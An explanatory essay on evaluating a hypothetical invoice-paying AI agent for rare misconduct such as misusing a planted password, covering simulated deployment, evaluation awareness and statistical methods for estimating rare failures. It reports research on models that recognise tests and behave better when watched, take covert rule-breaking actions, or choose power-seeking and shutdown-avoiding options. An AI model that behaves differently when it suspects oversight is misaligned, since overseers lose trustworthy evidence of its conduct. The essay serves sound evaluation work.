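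They also used 10,000 of the prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, ranking the models by how often a GPT-5.4 judge marked their replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

The close agreement between results from ordinary chats and from provocations is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that models that behave well in everyday conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high. A less encouraging explanation they suggest is that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or being too willing to comply. In that case, we can learn little about serious misconduct from the agreement between the two measures. They don't know which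 explanation is right, and without the other companies' private data they can't check the ranking against real use.

### Replaying last year's invoices

The invoice company is in some ways better placed than OpenAI. It owns its logs, it can include the attached files, and installing a new model probably doesn't change the invoices its suppliers send. To test a new version of the agent, the company can sample 100,000 of last year's 2 million invoices, restore each one to the point where the agent started work, and let the new version process it. A simulator replaces the bank, so no money moves. If the new version pays 1 in 500 invoices twice, the company will see about 200 double payments before adopting it.

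To make this work, the company has to save its logs and a copy of the shared drive as it was when each invoice arrived. The copy has to include folders that the old agent never opened, in case the new one searches more. The company can replace any real passwords in the copy with false ones in the same format.

If none of last year's invoices came with a password within the agent's reach, the simulation will find no misuse, even if the agent would misuse a password it could reach. Running all 2 million invoices instead of 100,000 wouldn't help, because a larger sample only helps with situations that occur in the old traffic but are rare (OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything below 1 in 200,000 messages).

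The company can test the invoice question almost exactly as the overseer finally stated it by adding the settings file, with a false password, to the papers for the same old invoices. Everything except the file comes from real work, so the scene is more realistic than one a tester writes from scratch.

But the accuracy figures from the OpenAI studies don't apply to an edited situation. Those studies could compare each forecast with what users later encountered, but the company has no record of its agent with a real password. The company could test its setup on new options that the agent does later get. Before giving the agent access to a new supplier portal, for example, it could simulate the portal, forecast how the agent will use it, and compare the forecast with the first month's logs. A good result would show that the simulator can represent a new option, though the agent would have permission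 to use the portal, unlike the password.

Editing also gives up one of the method's advantages, which is that everything before the agent's reply is real. This is presumably why GPT-5.2 was about as unlikely to think it was being tested in simulated conversations as in real ones. A password that the company planted among the papers might make the agent suspicious.

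## When the agent takes the situation for a test

An agent that finds a planted password may work out that somebody planted it. If it then leaves the password alone, the company has learned only what the agent does when it thinks it is being tested, and still doesn't know what it would do if it thought the password was real. Driving examiners have the same problem, since nearly everyone keeps to the speed limit during a driving test.

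Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. An agent can have it without scheming. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from three successive stages of training. The model mentioned tests in its reasoning much more often after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, than after either of the earlier two. They suggest that as a model learns to anticipate what graders reward, it may also learn to recognise when it is being graded.

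### What the observed rate leaves open

Suppose engineers run the password scene many times and the agent misuses the password in 1 run in 1,000. Let q be the share of runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, a its misuse rate in those runs, and b its misuse rate in the rest. Then

observed rate = qa + (1 − q)b

The company wants to know b. Since a can't be negative, (1 − q)b can't be more than the observed rate, so

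b ≤ observed rate / (1 − q)

If the agent believes it is in a test in 99% of the runs, b could be as high as 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1. An agent that never misused a password when it suspected a test, and misused one in ten when it didn't, would produce exactly the result the engineers saw. The limit depends heavily on q:

| Share of runs in which the agent believes it is in a test | Highest possible b, if the observed rate is 0.001 |
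|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1 |

More runs would make the observed rate more precise without lowering q. If q is 0.99, the engineers would need an observed rate below 1 in a million to show that b is below the company's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

The bound assumes that the engineers know q, that they have enough runs to know the observed rate, and that the agent either believes it is in a test or doesn't. An agent might instead think a test 30% likely and act a little more carefully. The bound also assumes that the agent would act in real work as it did in the runs where it suspected nothing, but it may not. It might miss the signs of a test mainly when it skims its papers, when it is also less likely to notice what the password opens. In that case b would be higher in real work than in the test.

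Real work can also look like a test. Let s be the share of real cases in which the agent wrongly believes it is in one. Its real misuse rate is sa + (1 − s)b, and subtracting the observed rate gives

real rate − observed rate = (q − s)(b − a)

So the test gives the right answer if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicions don't affect what it does. The test can also make the agent look more dangerous than it is in real work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a test because it thinks its actions there have no consequences. In that case, a is higher than b.

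### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

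Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 more recent transcripts, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The study included several models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each company's newest model scored highest among its own. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to detect tests also rises with model size, along a regular curve.

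For an overseer, the most useful figures come from Williams and colleagues, because they compared tests with real conversations and with simulated deployments. They used three measures on GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
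| The model reasons about how someone will oversee or score it, known as metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The separate copy, or detector, seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

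If the detector's figures are the shares of cases in which the agent believes it is in a test, then in the worst case, where a is 0, the real misuse rate is (1 − s)/(1 − q) times the observed one. For a traditional test with q at 98.9%, the real rate could be 86 times the observed rate. For a simulated deployment, q is at most 2.6 times 5.38%, or about 14%, so the real rate could be at most 1.1 times the observed rate.

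### Recognising a test without saying so

The detector's judgment can differ from the agent's belief. The detector read a finished transcript and answered a direct question about it, while the agent was working on a task and hadn't been asked. Li and colleagues treat the result of asking directly as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They add that this relies on the model answering honestly, which nobody has checked, and that the question may make the model think of a test.

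Mentions of a test in the agent's reasoning are closer to what we want to measure, but they miss cases where the agent recognizes a test without saying so. In GPT-5.2's alignment tests, the two measures gave values of q from 1.2% to 100%. With an observed rate of 0.001, b could be at most 0.0014 even at the highest rate of mentions, 26.8%, but it could be as high as 0.09 at a detection rate of 98.9%.

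How often a model mentions a test unprompted and how often it identifies one when asked can also move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the test as a test 12.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. An overseer who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less suspicious.

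Other published figures combine recognition of a test with its effect on the model's response. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores from Neo Research of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It describes the score as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its response. A model that recognised every test but never adjusted its response would score zero by that description, so the score doesn't give us q.

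Researchers can look for unspoken recognition in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a pattern in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But the prompts that looked most test-like internally were mostly not the ones where the model mentioned a test. The correlation between how test-like a prompt looked internally and whether the model mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen pattern.

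It is hard to know which of the two to trust, because there is usually no record of what the model took the situation to be. Donnelly and colleagues made a model that provides one. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on over 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training taught it to keep the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers then used the sign to label each run, and checked whether three kinds of tool for reading the model's internal activity could predict it. The best version of each tool had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 over four sets of prompts, and on one set none did better than chance. This was supposed to be an easy case, since the model relied on conspicuous cues. However, the study covers only one model, and the sign rarely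 appeared in agents' tasks, even when the instructions said the tasks were tests.

An overseer could also estimate how likely the model was to mention a test, even when it didn't. Aranguri does this in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, using the probabilities of the model's next tokens. In his experiments, the chance of at least one mention in 100 attempts was about 97%, though a single run would usually contain none.

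Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model referred to tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Experiments that change the agent's belief

The error also depends on how much the agent's belief affects its behavior, so knowing q is not enough. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, but the prompts that make them mention it may themselves make them more careful. To separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the prompt, researchers have to change the belief and keep the task the same.

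Some researchers have edited the model's reasoning to test whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed passages in which the model recognised a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Amelie Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open reasoning models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026) and found small effects at most. The experiments used different models and measured different behaviour, so both results could be right. Also, editing the text doesn't remove any recognition that the model leaves unstated. Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues report in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026)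 that teaching a model about tests can improve its safety scores even if it never mentions a test.

Other researchers have changed the prompt. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, they added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The models then mentioned tests more often, and the bias fell greatly. The researchers argue that the original bias was probably not due to the models already suspecting a test, because the note would then have made no difference. For an overseer, the result shows that a model's conduct can depend strongly on whether it believes it is being tested, though some of the effect may come from the note also hinting that the model should behave well. An independent researcher's draft, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, similarly reports that test-like wording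 predicted changes in refusals better than mentions of a test in the models' reasoning did.

Most of these studies measured answers to questions or refusals of harmful requests, which may not say much about an agent that finds a password. The invoice company could run its own experiment by telling the agent in some runs that it is in a test. The misuse rate in those runs is an estimate of a, and then

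b = (observed rate − qa) / (1 − q)

Suppose the observed rate of a behavior is 0.001 and the agent suspects a test half the time, so q is 0.5. If the rate when it suspects a test, a, is 0.0008, then the rate when it doesn't, b, is 0.0012. The estimate of b is less reliable when the agent nearly always suspects a test. With the same observed rate and q at 0.99, b is 0.001 if a is 0.001, but 0.0109 if a is 0.0009. The company would have to measure a to within a few hundred-thousandths to tell these cases apart, and it would still be assuming that an agent told about a test acts like one that has worked it out.

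### More realistic tests

Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise, and simulated deployment is the best evidence that this can work. But the company has to add the password to its old invoices itself, and making the planted file look more authentic may not make the test harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in the models it studied, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on whether the scenario was realistic. A convincing settings file won't help if no real company would store it with an invoice. Removing instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking also eliminated the awareness. But if the agent has such instructions in normal use, removing them for the test means testing a different agent.

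Real conversations can also contain cues that suggest a test. Li and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether a transcript was real depended partly on which model had written it. Every model they asked rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The differences persisted even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. In a simulated deployment, the old model's replies might therefore look odd to the new one. Williams and colleagues don't rule this out, because they measured GPT-5.2's awareness on its own conversations.

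### Suppressing the recognition

Testers can instead leave the test as it is and try to stop the agent from recognising it. The easiest way is to tell the agent that the situation is real. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model in its instructions that it was not being evaluated, the section sign appeared in under 1% of answers on every set of prompts. Telling the model that it was deployed had much less effect. On one set of exam questions, the sign still appeared in 98.3% of answers, perhaps because a deployed model can also be tested. Such statements are false, and an agent that had learned to expect them in tests could take them as evidence that it was being tested.

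Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also change it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when Anthropic suppressed some of Sonnet 4.5's internal features that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if its good behaviour in the tests had partly depended on recognising them.

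But the intervention may have made the model misbehave in some other way. Feng and colleagues investigated this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for the neurons (individual numbers in the model's internal calculations) whose values differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed each of those neurons at its average value in the rest of the reasoning. Fixing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated mentions of tests, and fixing more than 5,000 also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

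On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 of these neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, which restored about half of the lost refusals. The missing mentions of tests accounted for only 4 to 10% of the loss. Weaker unspoken awareness of being tested could explain at most the remaining 39 to 47%, some of which may come from other side effects. If the invoice agent misused passwords more often after a similar intervention, the company couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the agent no longer suspecting a test and how much from damage to its restraint.

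A better check is to use a model whose conduct in tests and in real use is known in advance. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write a certain kind of code annotation only in tests. Pushing its internal activity towards the pattern for real use made it write fewer annotations, even when the prompt still contained signs of a test. So an intervention can recover conduct that a test would otherwise hide, at least when researchers have trained the model to behave differently in tests. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance what conduct the intervention should recover. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) that the effects of such interventions varied between models in size and direction. Strong interventions can also stop a model from working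 properly, and Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from one of theirs.

### Making real work look like a test

The company could also make real passwords look like planted ones. Suppose it puts 2,000 dummy passwords a year among the papers for live invoices, and the agent also comes across 20 real ones. If the agent can't tell them apart, it suspects a test equally often with both, so q equals s. The agent then misuses real passwords at the same rate as dummies, and the company doesn't need to know q, a or b. If suspecting a test makes the agent more careful, it will be more careful with the real passwords too.

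This works only if the agent can't tell a dummy from the real thing before it acts. Logging in could reveal a dummy, so the company would have to count the login itself as misuse. An agent with no memory of earlier invoices also won't learn how common dummies are unless its training, notes or instructions include that information. The company has to keep planting them, since an agent that learns the practice has stopped may behave differently.

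The practice could also make the agent less careful. If it misuses passwords because it assumes they are all dummies, the tests will measure its misuse rate correctly, but the company will have encouraged it to treat the 20 real passwords the same way.

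## Estimating choices too rare to appear in tests

Suppose the company plants a password among the papers for 10,000 old invoices, and the agent leaves it alone every time. Even if the agent never suspects a test, this doesn't prove that its misuse rate is below the company's threshold of 1 in 10,000, let alone zero. An agent that misused one password in 20,000 would have about a 61% chance of misusing none in 10,000 runs.

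### What no failures prove

If the misuse rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If each of the company's 2 million invoices came with a password, that rate would mean 600 misuses a year. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that translates engineering requirements into a modelling language. The system had no failures in 604 cases, so its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. That bound applies only to cases like those tested.

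With only 20 passwords a year, at $50,000 per misuse, the same rate would mean an expected loss of just $300 a year.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 meets this standard, but it would complete 30,000 clean runs only 22% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. In 200,000 runs, this agent would misuse the password about 10 times, which gives an upper bound of about 8.5 in 100,000, below the limit of 1 in 10,000.

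Showing that misuse will probably never happen takes far more testing. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of no failures over the next n independent tasks, drawn from a stated pattern of use. For a 95% chance of no misuse in 2 million invoices with passwords, the misuse rate must be about 1 in 39 million. To show that the rate is this low, the company would need about 117 million runs without misuse, which is 58 years' worth of invoices.

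These figures all assume that failures are independent, which the same paper describes as reasonable when tasks are rare and the system's memory resets between them. But an agent that keeps notes carries information from one task to the next. If it writes down that a password works, it may misuse the password on every urgent invoice after that, and the failures will come in clusters.

### Elicitation probabilities

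A clean run doesn't show how likely the agent was to misuse the password, and misuse may be far more likely with one invoice than with another. The elicitation probability of an input is the probability that the agent's sampled response to it shows the specified behaviour.

Many inputs have a small probability of eliciting a behavior, which ordinary tests miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

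Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test input and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. As p rises from 0 to 1, −log p falls from infinity to 0, and the score rises from minus infinity to infinity. Because the score has no upper limit, extending a line through the highest scores can never give a probability above 1.

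Let Q be the score that one input in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a score is a straight-line function of that score:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula in this form. At least one version of Jones and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.

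Suppose the company measures the probability of misuse for 1,000 invoices, each with a password among its papers. The invoice at the top 1% has a p of 0.001, and the one at the top 0.1% has a p of 0.01. Then −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a fall of a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold:

| How rare | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
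| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

The formula gives the same answer. From the two measured points, a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. Since log 100,000 is 11.51, Q = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68) = −0.72. With the wrong sign on b, the forecast for 1 invoice in 100,000 would be 0.99 instead of 0.13.

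The riskiest of 2 million invoices would have a p of about 0.3. But the finance director asked about a randomly chosen invoice, so the answer depends on the average p. If the line held for all invoices, that average would be about 7 in 100,000, just under the threshold. More than a third of it would come from invoices rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the company has hardly tested.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores rather than two. They expect a line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of many values approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this scale. They chose it partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls steadily with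 the amount of optimisation, since trying more inputs and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation. These arguments make the line plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether it fits.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, p was the probability of one particular sentence containing the information, because the model can calculate this without generating answers.

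The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that went from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were that close. But the average error across the worst-case forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it in 72%.

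Another experiment was closer to the invoice case. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with various jobs and personalities. They gave those instructions to the same model and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose it. An overseer most needs a forecast in these cases, because in the others the problem has already appeared in testing. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

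Newer models have replaced all the Claude models in these experiments, so the same accuracy figures may not apply to a current agent. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of inputs.

The method is difficult to use with agents because an agent might reach the payment system by thousands of routes. Nobody can calculate the probability of misuse directly in that case, so the company would have to estimate it by running each invoice many times. Running 1,000 invoices 5,000 times each takes 5 million runs, and the company could measure the average misuse rate more reliably by running 5 million different invoices once each. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, which would save many of these runs.

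### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the sources of error in these forecasts. One is chance, because ten scores from one test set can't determine a line exactly, and this usually makes the forecast too high. Another is that the true curve may bend. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line among the riskiest inputs, and too low if they rise faster.

The most worrying error arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that causes most of the trouble. Suppose one invoice in 5,000 arrives during an outage with a message from a manager asking the agent to use the password. A test set of 1,000 invoices has an 82% chance of containing none. The line would then describe only ordinary invoices, but a year's work would include about 400 of the rare ones.

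Schwarzer and Niekum built a test with this structure. They gave a small model a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and measured how likely each of many prompts was to make the model reveal it. About 1 prompt in 300 was an attack that a program had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attacks, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one, so the forecast from the test set was too low. They also used toxic prompts that people had written, taken from WildChat, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. This forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

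Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting formula won't always help. If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no formula that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. They instead retrain the model so that its riskiest inputs fall closer to the line used for the forecast. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But a model can learn to do well on the measurement without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, beyond the part that is scored. They looked for this in a version of the game with a larger model and found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies. They recommend checking any retrained model with measurements not used in its training.

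### Making rare outputs common

Engineers can also make the rare behaviour more frequent in the test and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. It uses the same weights as the estimates from logged choices, except that the engineers choose the sampling distribution. If an input x has probability p(x) in real work and q(x) in the test, each misuse on that input is given weight p(x)/q(x).

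Suppose 1 invoice in 1,000 is both urgent and overdue, and the engineers build a test set of 10,000 invoices in which half are of this type. Each of these gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the agent misuses the password on 100 of them and on none of the others, the estimated rate of misuse is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 50,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 invoices would probably have contained no misuse.

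The estimate is uncertain because it also depends on the invoices that were not both urgent and overdue, which make up 99.9% of real work. The engineers ran 5,000 of these and found no misuse, but that result is still consistent with a misuse rate of 6 in 10,000, which is 30 times the estimate. Importance sampling gives a precise answer only if failures occur mainly where the engineers concentrated their tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' failures do cluster, and describes a program that locates the clusters from a small number of runs and concentrates its sampling there.

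Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem on small language models. The task, which they call low-probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model's output has a certain property when its inputs come from an exactly specified distribution. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token. To find the right answers, they ran three models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They chose target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

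The researchers tried two ways of choosing riskier inputs. The first uses individual tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score. The second starts with a whole input and repeatedly changes one token, favouring changes that raise the score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The first method was more accurate on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations.

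Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to outputs instead of inputs. They keep the request fixed and sample answers from an altered copy of the model, whose internal activity they have shifted towards harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To keep the weights from growing too large over a long answer, they mix the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

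The researchers also measured how much rewording a request changes the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was 1.3 in 10 million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for one of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning. The lower estimate is too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples, but the rewordings with the highest estimates did quickly produce harmful answers when sampled.

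The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its agent's model can't use it. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Estimating from activations

Importance sampling requires finding inputs that produce the behaviour, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that converts its input into a SHA-256 hash, a string of 256 bits. Nobody could find an input that gives one particular hash, but because hashes look random, it is easy to estimate that this hash would appear about 1 time in 2^256.

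Wu and Hilton therefore also tried estimating the probability from activations, the numbers the model calculates while processing an input. They recorded the final activations for n ordinary inputs and split each set into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder. They then paired every first part with every remainder, which turns n real cases into n² artificial ones, and counted how many pairs would produce the target. About 65,000 inputs give 4.3 billion pairs.

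The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose outages happen on 1 day in 1,000, and the only person who approves urgent payments is away on 1 day in 1,000. A company could estimate both rates from a few thousand days of records and multiply them to predict that the two happen together on 1 day in a million. But if that person also leaves to fix outages, the two will coincide far more often.

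In Wu and Hilton's tests, this method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. A cruder version, which fitted a bell curve to the target token's score relative to the highest score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. All of this work involved single tokens and inputs made of randomly chosen tokens, which is very different from an agent deciding over many steps whether to use a password.

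### Reaching a rare event in stages

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is the product of four probabilities of 1 in 10. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses. They then vary those prompts to create a new set, accepting only variations whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of those 100, and repeat the process.

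For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the original prompts produced at least 878 tokens. A tenth of the next set reached 1,719, a tenth of the set after that reached 8,118, and about a third of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. It took 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one response that long in the same number of runs. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs a measure of how close each run came to the event. For the invoice agent, the measure could be whether it opened the settings file, then the bank's login page, then the payment form.

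The prompts in this study were 40-token strings that a program generated from another model's vocabulary. When Eshra and colleagues generated them from a different model, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They stress that the results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but don't show how often anything happens in real use.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, take similar steps through a model's activations instead of its inputs. Using Wu and Hilton's small models, they found that methods that search for inputs often estimate the rarest probabilities as exactly zero, while combining separate parts of the activations tends to overestimate them. Their own method was usually more accurate when they penalised errors in both directions about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily,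 combining separate parts of the activations could be the better choice because it tends to overestimate. A company that would rather pay for unnecessary checks than lose money to misuse might reasonably prefer it.

### What the estimates assume

All of these methods assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, or from one that differs in ways the engineers know and can correct for. Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. If a fraudster discovers a wording that gets the invoice agent to use a password, they can send it 1,000 times. Invoices with that wording would then go from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2,000, and the original estimate would no longer apply.

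Extrapolation also assumes that no new mechanism takes effect beyond the range of the data. The company can check a forecast from 1,000 invoices by running another 100,000, but this doesn't test the line beyond that scale. Importance sampling depends less on the shape of the line, but it still misses any cause of misuse that the engineers' search doesn't find.

Wu and Hilton discuss the especially hard case of a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing it on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real situation some probability, then estimating the chance of disastrous behaviour across the whole distribution. For the invoice agent, the sign might be a confirmation from the real bank that the simulator never reproduces. If the agent misused passwords only after receiving this confirmation, its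 elicitation probability would be close to zero for every test invoice, and the line through those scores would predict almost no misuse, however many invoices the company tested.

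## Asking the agent, and reading its internal states

The company could also ask the agent whether it would use a password it found. Asking takes seconds, and it covers situations that nobody can safely stage, such as finding the real password. But a model has learned from many people's accounts of why they do things, so its answer can be convincing even when it is false. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times.

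### Scoring a self-prediction

A self-prediction is a model's statement of what it would do in a described situation. Researchers score it by running the same model on that situation in a separate conversation and comparing what it does with what it predicted. For example, the company could ask its agent whether it would pay, hold or query a certain invoice, then give the invoice to a fresh copy of the agent.

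The agent's score for predicting its own actions should be compared with a baseline. Guessing randomly among three actions is right a third of the time, and if the agent pays 80% of invoices, always answering "pay" is right 80% of the time. Another model's predictions of the agent's actions are a harder baseline to beat. If that model does equally well, the agent's answers probably reflect general knowledge about AI systems, and they may be wrong in the cases where this agent is unusual.

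Accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent predicts its own rare acts. If an agent misuses one password in 20,000, the answer "I wouldn't" is right 99.995% of the time. To show that it can predict the misuse, the agent would have to give a probability or pick out the cases where misuse is most likely.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models about one property of an answer they would give, such as its second character or whether it favoured the wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

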